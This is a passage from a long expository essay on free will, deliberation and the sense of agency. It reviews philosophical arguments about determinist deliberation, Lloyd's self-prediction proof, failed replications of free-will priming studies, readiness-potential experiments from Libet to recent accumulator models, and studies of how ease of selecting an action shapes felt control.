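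Dana Nelkin, another philosopher who thinks that determinists can deliberate consistently, notes that the man can still deliberate about which handle to try. She requires deliberators to believe that their deliberation explains why they do one thing and not another. Kapitan's first presumption excludes the two-door case in a similar way. These philosophers require a belief about cause and effect, which is close to a control estimate and does not include a belief that the past is open.

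Caruso also briefly argues from his own experience that a determinist can deliberate rationally. He decided what to wear that morning by considering the weather, whom he might see and what looked best, and he believed in determinism throughout. This shows that determinists deliberate, which nobody disputes, but not that his beliefs were consistent while he deliberated. He needs the two conditions to show that.

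### Betty and the neuroscientists

In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen tries to describe someone who meets all these conditions and still cannot deliberate rationally. Betty, who is in debt, can press a left button to receive $1,000 or a right button to give the money to the charity Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to settle which button she will press. She also believes that while she deliberates, they will briefly strengthen her selfish tendencies so that she presses left, or weaken them so that she presses right. She does not know which way the coin fell.

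To argue that Betty cannot deliberate, Cohen compares her to Alex, who is watching billiards on television. Which ball goes in depends on the player's next shot, and Alex knows that he cannot influence it, so he cannot rationally deliberate about whether to let a given ball go in. Cohen applies the same principle to Betty, because she cannot influence the neuroscientists and what they do is enough to fix which button she presses. He then changes the story in stages. In the second version, the neuroscientists programmed Betty at the start of her life. In the third, her community's training practices shaped how she reasons, and in the fourth, she simply believes in determinism. Cohen sees no relevant difference between one stage and the next, and concludes that an ordinary determinist cannot deliberate rationally either.

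Caruso answers that Alex and Betty obviously differ, because the causes of the billiard shot bypass Alex altogether, whereas the causes of the button press work through Betty's own decision. Cohen had anticipated this reply and called the exception for one's own decisions ad hoc. It isn't, because deliberation is about one's own decisions. Caruso adds that Cohen has confused two kinds of control. Caruso thinks determinism rules out the free will needed for people to deserve blame, but he holds that deliberation requires only that one's decision help cause the action. On this view, Betty can deliberate in all four versions.

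He may be conceding too little. In Cohen's first version, Betty presses the button that the coin picked even if she judges the other one better. She meets Pereboom's efficacy condition only because it applies "under normal conditions", and she knows that hers aren't normal. Cohen also considers a weaker condition, which requires only that she believe she might act on her judgement in her actual conditions. But the man with two doors meets that condition too, since the door he judges best might be the unlocked one. An ordinary determinist believes that her judgement will usually decide what she does, so she can accept that Betty has no point in deliberating but deny that this is true of herself. Nelkin takes a similar view of people who learn that someone will manipulate them.

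### Why the chooser seems free

If deliberation does not require a belief in metaphysical free will, something else must explain why the options seem open. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) compares three explanations that use only ordinary beliefs. In all three, a deliberator's evidence does not force her to a conclusion about what she will do, but the explanations differ on why. Fernandes's example is Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading.

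J. David Velleman identifies a decision with a belief about what one is going to do. He thinks that agents have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, and so they tend to do what they expect to do. For example, if Tamsin is somewhat inclined both to go to bed and to stay up reading, this desire leads her to do whichever she comes to believe she will do. She knows that either belief would make itself true, so she may adopt either "without risk of being wrong". Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. On his account, people mistake this freedom to believe they will do either thing for a real possibility of doing either.

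James Joyce and Jenann Ismael change one part of Velleman's account, in which the belief causes the fact that makes it true. They hold that Tamsin's decision to go to bed is her belief that she is deciding to go to bed. The belief is itself the fact that makes it true, much as saying "I promise" is the act of promising. This version doesn't need a desire to know what one is doing.

The third explanation is that Tamsin seems free partly because she does not know what she will decide. Isaac Levi held that an agent can treat an option as available only if her beliefs have not already ruled it out, and Kapitan says something similar. Levi went further and argued that a deliberator cannot assign probabilities to her own choices. His reason was that probabilities are usually measured by offering bets, and a bet on what Tamsin will do gives her a new reason to do it. Fernandes replies that this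 shows only that bets are a poor way to measure such probabilities. Tamsin can think she will probably go to bed, and plan her morning accordingly, while she is still deciding.

The accounts disagree about whether Tamsin can still deliberate after her partner, who is reliable about these things, tells her that she will go to bed. Velleman, Joyce and Ismael say she can believe him completely and still deliberate, because her freedom does not depend on what her evidence shows. On Levi's account, she has nothing left to decide once she is certain that she will go to bed.

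Fernandes makes two objections to the accounts that treat decisions as beliefs:

- They give Tamsin epistemic freedom in the wrong cases. Suppose she believes her partner's prediction, and this belief is what tips her towards bed. She has believed what the evidence supported, as she might believe a weather forecast. Yet her belief makes itself true, and so would the belief that she will take a bath, so she has the same licence as when she decides. The licence therefore cannot explain why people seem free only when they decide.
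- A belief that would be justified once she had it is not one that she is justified in forming now. Tamsin's son Carlo has noticed that whatever he believes Santa will bring, within reason, duly arrives. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Carlo knows that the belief in a toy bear would come true, but he has no grounds for it yet, and forming it would be wishful thinking. The same is true if he learns that his mother does the shopping.

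She traces both problems to a hidden assumption, that agents seem to themselves able to form either belief. Raamy is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim across a river full of crocodiles, he would do it. But he is so frightened of crocodiles that he cannot form the belief, and he knows this. Swimming the river therefore does not seem to him to be an open option, even though believing he would do it would make it true. For it to seem open on Velleman's account, Raamy must also seem to himself able to form the belief. But if agents already seem to themselves able to form whichever of these beliefs they like, and the beliefs are their decisions, then they already seem able to decide either way, and the account has assumed what it set out to explain.

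These objections are convincing, but they do not prove the ignorance account, which Fernandes calls promising without fully defending. Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Someone adding up a long column of figures does not know the total until she finishes, yet she does not feel free to choose it. She does not believe that the total depends on what she decides. Kapitan's two presumptions together handle this case, because the sum fails the first of them. It is less clear whether they also explain the feeling of freedom. Kapitan suggests that this feeling does not always accompany deliberation and arises only when people also reflect on what they are doing.

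### Lloyd's proof that deciders cannot always predict themselves

Deliberators are usually ignorant of what they will decide. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that they have to be. Seth Lloyd, who works on the physics of computation, assumes that any decision process obeying the known laws of physics could in principle run on a computer. He considers deciders that answer yes or no to numbered problems within a time limit, with silence counting as no. The deciders are numbered too. His proof has the same structure as Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish:

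1. Suppose that some general method can work out, within the time limit, what any decider will answer to any problem.
2. Build a contrary decider. Given problem number k, it uses the method to find out what decider k would answer to problem k, and gives the opposite answer.
3. The contrary decider also finishes within the time limit, so it is somewhere on the list of deciders. Call its number g.
4. Give it problem g. It must answer the opposite of what decider g answers to problem g. But it is decider g, so it must answer the opposite of what it answers.

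Any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. Turing's original argument shows that, even with unlimited time, no method can always tell whether a decider will reach a decision. Both results hold whether or not the deciders are deterministic. Lloyd extends the argument to deciders that answer questions about their own future decisions and finds that they, too, must sometimes fail or run out of time.

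Lloyd's proof shows only that a method covering all cases must be slow in some of them, and it does not identify which ones. This is weaker than some of his summaries of the result, such as that simulating oneself is less efficient than being oneself. A particular person may be able to predict a particular choice easily, and nothing in the proof implies that choosing between a jumper and a thermostat is one of the slow cases.

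Lloyd gives an example from his own life. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew he would, because she remembered his previous orders and did not need to simulate his deliberation. He could have remembered them too. Since his choice was easy to predict, it cannot have seemed open to him because predicting it was impossible; it was enough that he had not predicted it.

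By Lloyd's criteria, a thermostat would not regard itself as free, because it is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system might, since it allocates memory to its own operations and cannot predict the outcome of its scheduling before doing it. Lloyd adds that such a system need not be conscious in any human sense, and he does not claim that unpredictability produces consciousness. His argument therefore bears on why a reasoning system might truthfully report that it doesn't yet know what it will do, but it does not explain why not knowing should feel like anything.

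### Experiments that weaken the belief

Psychologists have studied what happens when people believe less in free will. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler began this work in 2008 with two experiments. In one, participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, or a passage from the same book that did not mention it. In the other, they read and pondered statements for or against free will. Participants who read the material against free will reported believing in it less and were more willing to cheat on a test. In later experiments, researchers reported that similar texts made people more aggressive and less helpful.

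Other researchers looked for effects on the control of action. *A Proposal for a Scientifically-Informed and Instrumentalist Account of Free Will* describes a study by Rigoni and colleagues, who adapted Libet's clock procedure. Participants who had read a text against free will had a smaller readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas before a self-initiated movement. Rigoni and colleagues also reported that such participants slowed down less after a mistake, which psychologists treat as a sign of weaker control. *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* reports that an implicit measure of agency dropped while participants' explicit sense of agency stayed the same. If that measure was intentional binding, the drop is weak evidence that anyone felt less in control.

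Several of the main findings then failed to replicate. In *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on slowing after mistakes, using the same task and Crick text but a larger online sample and a preregistered plan. They did not reproduce the effect. Other teams could not reproduce the effect on cheating.

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The texts and statements used in them lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17, where 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one. Belief in free will was 0.42 lower than in comparison groups that had read material in favour of free will, but only 0.18 lower than in groups that had read something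 neutral.

The evidence for effects on behaviour was much weaker:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour, all kinds | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, and that result came mostly from small studies. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, the effects in published small studies will be too large on average. The average effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones, and when Genschow, Cracco and colleagues corrected for the bias, the average fell to zero. Such corrections can lower the estimate too much, especially with so few experiments.

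They also examined 49 significant results on all kinds of outcome. Many of the p-values should be far below the usual threshold of 0.05 if an effect is real, and they should be spread evenly below it if there is no effect. The distribution was almost flat, and the slight evidence for a real effect disappeared when they left out the single strongest result. They conclude that there is no clear evidence for effects on behaviour, attitudes or thinking, and none that rules such effects out. Experiments that had demonstrably lowered belief in free will did not show a larger effect on antisocial behaviour than the rest, so a failure to change people's beliefs does not explain the lack of clear evidence.

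Newer studies mostly support the same conclusion. Katzir and Genschow (2022), in *Automatic or controlled*, had participants switch between tasks, which requires overriding the response they have just been using. Weakening their belief in free will did not make them less controlled or more reliant on automatic impulses, and most of the evidence positively favoured no effect. *The impact of free will beliefs on implicit learning* (2022) tested whether people would learn a hidden sequence of movements faster if they believed less in free will. The experiment weakened their belief but did not change their learning. Both studies were registered reports, meaning that a journal accepted the study plan before the researchers collected the data.

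Even the change in belief may be smaller than it seems. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, found that a text against free will still affected people's answers a week later. In a third experiment, they kept participants from connecting the later questionnaire with the reading session, and the lasting effect disappeared. Some participants in the earlier experiments may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

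None of this work shows an impaired ability to choose. A participant who cheats makes a morally worse choice, but still compares honesty with a larger payment and picks one. The published experiments that Genschow, Cracco and colleagues list measured such things as helping, prejudice, gratitude and risk-taking. None measured whether participants became unable to reach a decision, or worse at finding the option that suited their own aims. The closest are two experiments in which people who had read material against free will thought less about how things might have gone otherwise (counterfactual thinking). Comparing options requires something similar. But these two experiments are among the 49 significant results with the almost flat distribution, and imagining somewhat fewer alternatives is very different from imagining none.

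The experiments are also a poor test of Kant's claim. The questionnaires measure belief in free will in general, but Kant's claim is about how someone must regard her own will when she acts. A participant can agree that free will is an illusion and a minute later treat tea and coffee as equally open to her. The texts shift the average answer by less than a third of a standard deviation, so most participants probably still believed in free will when they did the next task. People who have rejected free will for years would be a better test. Caruso is one of them, and he had no trouble picking a shirt, but van Inwagen would say that Caruso's behaviour showed he still believed he was free, despite his philosophy.

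## When the sense of deciding arises in the brain's preparation for action

General beliefs about free will seem to make little difference to how people select actions. The feeling of deciding might matter more, because it accompanies particular acts. But it can help select an act only if it arises before the selection is complete. If the woman in the cold office first feels that she is deciding to turn the dial after her brain has committed her hand to turning it, the feeling comes too late to influence that choice.

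Researchers have mostly studied when the sense of deciding arises by using the readiness potential, a negative voltage on the scalp that builds up slowly before self-initiated movements and can begin a second or more in advance. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered it in 1965. Other brain activity obscures it in a single recording, so researchers record many movements, line up the recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

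### Libet's clock

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) compared the start of the potential with the moment when people first feel that they want to move. They tested six students and obtained enough usable data from five. Each student watched a clock with a spot of light for a hand, a design that Haggard and colleagues later adapted. After the spot had made at least one full turn, the student abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever he or she felt like it, ideally without planning when. The student then reported where the spot had been when the wish to move first appeared. Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active, and each average combined 40 movements.

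On average, the students reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds (ms) before the muscle became active. In the 20 most typical series of spontaneous movements, the readiness potential began 535 ms before muscle activity and 343 ms before the reported urge. When the students had done some planning, the potential began about a second before the movement and about 800 ms before the reported urge. In five other spontaneous series, the potential started late, on average 87 ms before the reported urge.

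People may misread a moving clock, so Libet and colleagues ran two checks. When the students timed a weak pulse to the hand, they placed it 47 ms too early on average. When they timed their movement, they placed it 86 ms before the muscle became active. Correcting for the first error moves the reported urge to about 150 ms before the movement, which widens the gap. Errors of this size could matter in the five series with a late potential, but they cannot account for a gap of 350 ms.

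The argument from these numbers runs as follows:

1. The readiness potential reflects the brain's preparation for this particular movement.
2. It begins about 550 ms before the movement.
3. The person becomes aware of wanting to move only about 200 ms before it.
4. So the brain starts the movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it.

Many people have drawn the stronger conclusion that the brain had already decided by then, 550 ms before the movement, which assumes that the start of the potential marks a commitment to move. Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, did not accept that the outcome was fixed so early. He thought people could still veto the movement in the last 200 ms, so conscious will might control an act it had not started.

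The experiment also measured an experience narrower than the sense of choosing. Libet and colleagues offered the students several words for it, including "decision", but the students usually settled on "wanting" or "urge". They had only one movement to make, and their only alternative was to wait a little longer.

### Noise that reaches a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, rejected the premise that the start of the potential marks a commitment. Libet's instructions give people no reason to move at one moment and not another. Schurger and colleagues proposed that the brain copes with this by raising activity in its motor areas close to the level that triggers a movement, and then letting random fluctuations do the rest. Their model updates the activity, x, in small steps of time:

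```
change in x = (I − k·x)·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt
```

I is a constant upward push on x, which represents the participant's knowledge that she is supposed to move fairly soon. The leak, k, pulls x down, more strongly the higher x is. The noise, ξ, is a random number drawn from a normal distribution at each step, and c sets its size. Schurger and colleagues used I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and steps of 0.001 seconds. The participant moves when x first reaches a threshold of 0.298.

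Without noise, x would rise to I/k = 0.22, where the push and the leak cancel out, and stay there. It would never reach the threshold of 0.298, so the participant would never move. With noise, x fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it eventually crosses the threshold, at a time that isn't fixed in advance.

Averaging backwards from the movement nevertheless produces a slow ramp:

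1. On each trial x drifts up and down. It may come close to the threshold several times and fall back before it finally crosses.
2. The researcher lines up the trials at the crossing. At that moment x is at the threshold on every trial, which is well above its usual level.
3. x changes very little from one millisecond to the next, and a departure from 0.22 takes about 1.4 seconds to shrink by half. Shortly before the crossing, x was therefore already fairly high on most trials.
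4. Further back, the trials have less in common. x was high on some and low on others, so the average is close to its ordinary level.
5. The average therefore climbs from the ordinary level to the threshold. The near misses, when x rose in the same way and no movement followed, do not show up as rises because nothing lines them up.

Coin tosses can produce the same effect. Suppose a count starts at zero, goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails, and the run ends when the count first reaches three. The last two tosses of every run must be heads, because the count can reach three only from two, and it must have reached two from one, since the run would already have ended if it had been at three. Anyone looking back from the end of a run will therefore see the count rise, even though every toss was fair.

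Schurger and colleagues chose the push, leak and threshold to match how long their volunteers waited before moving. With the same values, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential, accounting for 96% of the variation in the average curve between 3 seconds and 150 ms before the button press. They place the commitment to move at the moment when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the press. Their volunteers reported the urge to move 152 ms before the press, so on this account the gap that Libet found disappears.

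A model can fit a curve and still be wrong, so they also tested a new prediction. Clicks interrupted the volunteers at random times, and the volunteers had to press the button as soon as they heard one. If brain activity is always fluctuating, some clicks will arrive when it is near the threshold, and the responses to those clicks should be fast. As predicted, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. The volunteers could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not predict it. If readiness simply grew with waiting, the fast responses should have come later in the trial than the slow ones, but they did not.

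Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that the potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations. The model's details are also unsettled. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, explored a version in which the noise is correlated over time, as noise in the brain is known to be. But if any model of this kind is right, the start of the average curve does not correspond to an event in the brain, so it makes no sense to ask whether the urge came before or after it.

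The noise also determines less about an action than it may seem to. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. She will drink from it sooner or later because she wants coffee. The noise may explain why she reaches for it at a particular moment and not half a second later.

### Choices that matter

Noise is a plausible way to decide when to flex a wrist, because the timing doesn't matter, but it would be a poor way to make an important choice, such as which career to pursue. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary and deliberate choices by asking volunteers to choose between pairs of charities. In the deliberate condition, the choice could determine which charity received $1,000. In the arbitrary condition, both charities could receive $500 whichever one the volunteer picked. The readiness potential appeared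 before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones.

If this is right, Libet's result does not extend to the choices people care about most, because the readiness potential it relies on is missing from them. An unconscious process could still make those choices without producing a readiness potential, so the missing signal does not show that conscious thought makes them.

Other evidence conflicts with the 2019 finding. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the potential was larger before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. It also describes a model in which the same accumulator handles both kinds of choice. In this model, noise mostly drives the accumulator to its threshold when the options are equally good. When they are not, the person's preferences,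 goals and outside information mostly drive it there, which is what makes the choice deliberate.

### Interrupting people before they move

The students in Libet's experiment reported their urges after moving, so their reports may partly be judgements formed afterwards. Some researchers instead interrupt people before they move and ask whether they were already preparing to. Earlier experiments of this kind found a readiness potential before the interruption when people answered yes and none when they answered no, which suggested that the potential accompanies a conscious intention.

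In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) suspected that some of those people had been too close to moving to stop. They asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On roughly 40% of trials, a tone sounded before they pressed, and the students had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard it. Anyone who pressed within 200 ms of the tone had evidently heard it too late to stop, and Gavenas and colleagues analysed those trials separately.

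In the 20 students who showed a readiness potential, the voltage just before the tone was about the same whether they answered yes or no. The Bayes factor was 0.091, or about 11 to 1 in favour of no difference. Trials on which the students failed to stop did show a potential, much like the one before ordinary movements. When Gavenas and colleagues mixed these trials with the "yes" trials, they found a larger potential before "yes" answers, as in the earlier work. The late part of the potential may therefore accompany an intention, but they found no sign that the early part does.

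They then simulated several ways the brain might produce both the movements and the answers. In the traditional account, the potential starts with an unconscious decision, and people answer yes if the tone comes after that point. This account predicted a difference that the recordings did not show. The simulation that matched best combined Schurger's noisy accumulator with answers that depended on whether activity rose or fell in the 200 ms after the tone. If people do answer this way, their answers partly reflect brain activity that occurred after the tone.

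The evidence for this last step is thin. Under the model, the voltage after the tone should slope differently for the two answers. Gavenas and colleagues did not find this, though the brain's large response to the tone could have hidden it. Simulated answers unrelated to the accumulator matched the voltage before the tone equally well. The students may have relied on another signal, possibly a rhythm of 12 to 20 cycles per second over the motor cortex, which weakens before movements. This rhythm was weaker before "yes" answers by the usual significance test, but the Bayes factor of 0.71 was inconclusive.

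Drawing on five earlier experiments by the same team, *Tuning into the brain* (2025) argues instead that the potential is one of the ingredients from which people construct a report of an intention, and that in some experiments it prompts the report. This fits Libet's task, in which some students described "watching for" the urge so that they could time it. A person who is monitoring herself for an urge may well detect the late stages of her own preparation. She would then report when she detected the preparation, and the feeling would result from preparing to move. She could still use what she had detected, for instance to stop herself from moving.

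The proposal is compatible with the results of Gavenas and colleagues if the late part of the potential supplies the information. It is harder to defend if the early part does, because that part was the same whether or not people said they were preparing.

The method of questioning also affects when an intention seems to begin. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, experimenters interrupted people who were typing words. The closer the next word was, the more likely the typists were to report an intention to type it, and in the second experiment the intention was estimated to start about 1.3 seconds before the word (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.8 seconds). That is more than six times as long before the act as the urge in Libet's experiment. But the acts differ, since a word is part of a longer task and a typist may have it in mind well before her fingers move. Gavenas and colleagues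 also point out that if people take 300 ms after an interruption to work out whether they are preparing, the estimate will be 300 ms too early. A correction of that size would still leave the typists' intentions about a second before the word.

### Predicting a movement before it happens

A brain signal that marks a decision to move should allow an observer to predict the movement. Averaging brain activity before movements cannot show whether it does, because this leaves out times when the signal appeared but no movement followed. *From intention to action* (Jeay-Bizot, 2026) tested prediction by including trials without movement. Fifteen volunteers watched a slideshow of nature pictures. On some trials they pressed a button to change the picture whenever they liked, and on others it changed by itself after a similar delay. The study then tested whether a computer program could identify the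 type of trial from half-second stretches of brain activity.

The average voltage began to build up slowly about 1.1 seconds before the press, as judged by eye. But the program did little better than guessing until about 0.1 seconds before the press. Just after the press, it scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it could detect movement-related activity when it was present.

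Earlier studies had reported predicting movements much further in advance. Many of them compared activity shortly before a movement with activity a few seconds earlier in the same trial. This comparison is misleading for any signal that drifts slowly, because two moments far apart will usually differ, and lining up the trials at a movement makes the difference consistent. When Jeay-Bizot used this method, the program seemed to predict the press a second or more earlier than with the proper comparison, and it also "predicted" events in simulated noise that contained no early signal.

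The brain may already have committed to a press even when the program failed to predict it. Scalp electrodes blur the activity of many millions of cells, and the program did succeed earlier for a few of the volunteers. Animal work seems to suggest that the brain commits earlier. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports predicting when mice would pull a lever for water 3 to 5 seconds in advance, using recordings from across the surface of the brain. But the experiment had no independent comparison condition without movement, so slow drift may explain some of its success. Even a genuine prediction might reflect rising thirst or restlessness, which make a pull more likely but don't guarantee it.

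In another of Jeay-Bizot's studies, the early brain signals before decisions that felt spontaneous did not predict which option the person would choose. A further study used a new method to time the start of intentions, based on how far suggestion can shift people's reports. The result was closer to the start of the brain signals than older methods had found. Jeay-Bizot concludes that researchers have not yet shown that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them. This is a fair reading of the evidence on spontaneous movements, although better recordings might still show that they are.

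### Free and forced choices

If the sense of choosing came from a special mechanism for free decisions, one might expect brain activity to differ between choosing freely and doing the only thing available. Fong and colleagues compared the two in 49 adults. On free trials, participants saw a balloon in two colours and picked one for a rainbow-themed party. On forced trials, the balloon had a single colour and they had to take it. In both cases they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and indicated the colour only afterwards, so the movement was the same whatever they chose. Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86 seconds.

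Fong and colleagues examined three signals. The first is a positive voltage over the back of the head, which builds up as people gather evidence about what they see in perception experiments. The second is the strength of certain rhythms over the motor cortex, which falls as people get ready to move. The third is a readiness potential over the left side of the brain, which controls the right hand. A signal that tracks a developing decision should change faster when the decision is quick, and should reach about the same level just before the response however long the decision took.

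The first two signals largely behaved this way in both free and forced choices. The readiness potential also reached a similar level each time, but its slope was not reliably related to the speed of the decision. Fong and colleagues suggest that it may be a late gate that releases the movement rather than a record of the developing decision. None of the three signals differed reliably between free and forced choices just before the key press.

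This suggests that picking a favourite colour and identifying the only colour on the screen end in much the same way. It does not show that the two feel the same, because participants did not rate how free they felt. The difference in feeling could come from an earlier stage, when people notice that they have two options, or from activity that these signals do not capture. Picking a balloon is also a minor decision, and the forced trials required one too, since participants had to identify and remember the colour.

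### The objection that there is no moment of decision

All these experiments look for a point at which the brain decides. Tom James, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, doubts that the brain has a separate decision process. Nield (2026) summarises his argument in *A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions*. James objects to the idea that the brain first senses, then thinks and then acts. He thinks the feeling of deliberating and the act itself arise from the same continuous activity, which links perception and movement in a loop.

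One of James's comparisons is with a university that "decided to close early". The phrase is useful shorthand for many meetings and telephone calls, none of which need have been the decision. Another is with a robot that follows two rules, to turn towards its target and to avoid collisions. It may travel along the walls of a room as if it had chosen a strategy, although its designers built in no system for choosing one. James also warns of an infinite regress, because a central controller in the brain would be like a person inside the head, who would need another person inside his own head to decide anything.

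The regress argument works against a controller with all the abilities of a whole person, but it does not rule out a simple decision step. McCarthy's deterministic chooser has such a step, and it needs no smaller chooser inside it to compare two results. Experiments would have to show whether the brain has one too, and James offers none. The robot shows that behaviour can look like a decision without a decision step, but not that human choices come about in the same way.

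His view does expose an assumption in the debate about Libet, that a decision happens at an exact moment. If a decision is instead spread over a second of interacting activity, the feeling of deciding cannot come before or after it as a whole. Researchers can still ask narrower questions that don't depend on this assumption, for example how late a person can stop a movement, or how early her brain activity reveals which option she will take.

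### What the order of events can show

If a feeling reliably began only after the brain had irrevocably selected a movement, it could not have helped to select that movement. Timing could establish no more than this, and doing so would require good estimates of when the feeling begins and when the brain commits to the movement. Researchers have neither. When measured with a clock, the feeling begins about 200 ms before a wrist movement, but when measured by interrupting people, it begins more than a second before a typed word. The brain might commit 550 ms before the movement, if the readiness potential marks the commitment, or about 150 ms before, if the crossing of a threshold does. The second estimate is so close to the reported time of the urge that a clock people misread by 50 ms cannot show which came first.

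Libet's proposal of a conscious veto faces a similar difficulty. Gavenas and colleagues treat about 200 ms before a movement as the last moment at which people can stop it. If the urge also arises then, people have almost no time to veto it. But that limit comes from experiments in which people stopped in response to an external signal, which takes time to register. Someone who stops on her own initiative may be able to do so slightly later.

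Even if the feeling of deciding clearly came before a movement, the feeling need not have caused the movement. A thermostat might have a light that always comes on when the boiler starts, before the room warms up, but the light doesn't heat the room. Similarly, the process that produces a movement could also produce the feeling of deciding, which would reach awareness a little before the hand moves. Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce urges to move, as a later section describes, but it may change the preparation as well as the feeling, so it may not show whether the feeling itself causes movement.

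A feeling that came too late for one movement might still help the person to stop, or to learn from the result and choose better next time. The intervals also leave out earlier decisions. Libet's students had agreed to flex their wrists before the first trial began, so when the spot started circling, they only had to decide exactly when to do it.

The interval between the potential and the urge therefore does not show whether the feeling is useful or a by-product. The same experiment provides more direct evidence against the strongest claim, that selecting any action requires the feeling. When Libet and colleagues asked the five students whether they had ever moved without a prior urge, three said that they had a few times, and that these movements had surprised them. They may have had an urge and forgotten it within seconds. Otherwise, they moved without first feeling that they wanted to,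 at a moment that no one else had chosen.

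## How the feeling of control is built up during an action

The urge to move is only a small part of what people feel when they act. A woman reaching for a thermostat also feels, more or less strongly, that she controls her hand and what the dial does. This feeling comes partly from how she selected the action, before her hand moved, and partly from continuously checking the movement against a prediction.

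### Ease of selection

Most experiments on agency change what happens after an action, for instance by delaying its effect. Dorit Wenke and her co-workers instead changed how easily people selected the action. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, review this experiment and its successors. A typical trial runs as follows:

1. An arrow pointing left or right, the prime, appears for 17 ms, too briefly for participants to notice it.
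2. After another 34 ms a visible arrow appears, which also masks the prime. Participants press the left or right key, as this second arrow indicates.
3. A coloured circle appears a few tenths of a second later.
4. Participants rate how much control they felt over the circle. In Wenke's original version they did this at the end of each block of trials.

When the two arrows point in opposite directions, the two responses compete, so people are slower and make more mistakes than when the arrows point the same way. The colour of the circle depended on both the key pressed and whether the prime had matched it, so the colours were equally predictable after matching and non-matching primes. Participants still reported more control over the colours that followed matching primes. They had not seen the primes, so they could not have based their ratings on beliefs about them.

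Matching primes usually make people faster, so participants may have felt more control simply because they noticed their speed. Chambon and Haggard tested this by lengthening the pause before the visible arrow, which reverses the usual effect and makes people slower and more error-prone after matching primes. Participants still reported more control after these primes. The term "selection fluency", or "ease of selection", is therefore slightly misleading. The feeling of control seems to depend on whether people perform the action that the prime first activated, even if it takes them longer.

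Conflict during selection has a small effect on ratings of control. *Integrating prospective and retrospective cues to the sense of agency* (Sidarus, Vuorre and Haggard, 2017) pooled seven experiments, four with hidden primes and three with visible distracting letters. Conflict changed the ratings by 0.16 on a log-odds scale (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.22). For someone whose ratings average about 60% of the maximum, this is the difference between 58% and 62%. In the experiments where participants were told to attend to when the circle appeared, an extra 100 ms of delay lowered the ratings by about the same amount.

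An effect of this size is easy to miss. *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming*, which tested 38 people, some with functional movement disorders (movement problems without structural damage to the nervous system), found no reliable difference between matching and opposing primes. The effect can also reverse when people see the primes. In *You should read this!* (2014), participants could press whichever button they liked. Hidden primes had the usual effect, but visible matching primes lowered participants' sense of agency. Someone who sees an arrow and then follows it may well feel that it influenced her.

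*Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues, 2017) compared the effects of difficult selection and an actual loss of control. Students played a computer game in 30-second rounds, using a mouse to move a box so that it caught some falling items and avoided others. In some rounds, it was harder to tell which items to catch. In some, the program added a wave to the box's movement, so that it no longer followed the mouse accurately. The table shows how far each change lowered the students' ratings of control, in percentage points.

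| What made selection harder | Drop from harder selection | Drop from the distorted box |
|---|---|---|
| Visual noise over the items | 6.1 | 49.6 |
| Ambiguous shades of grey | 1.3 | 37.9 |
| Conflicting letters beside the target letter | 6.7 | 31.5 |

The link between action and outcome affected the students' sense of control far more than the difficulty of selection did. Because researchers can make a distortion as strong as they like, the comparison is fairer when both changes reduce accuracy by similar amounts. This was the case in the second experiment, and distorting the box's movement still had a much larger effect on sense of control than making the greys ambiguous. Ambiguous greys had a reliable effect, of 3.3 points, only when the box moved accurately. In the third experiment, most of the effect of conflicting letters disappeared once the analysis accounted for how well the students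 thought they had played, whereas the effect of visual noise in the first experiment did not.

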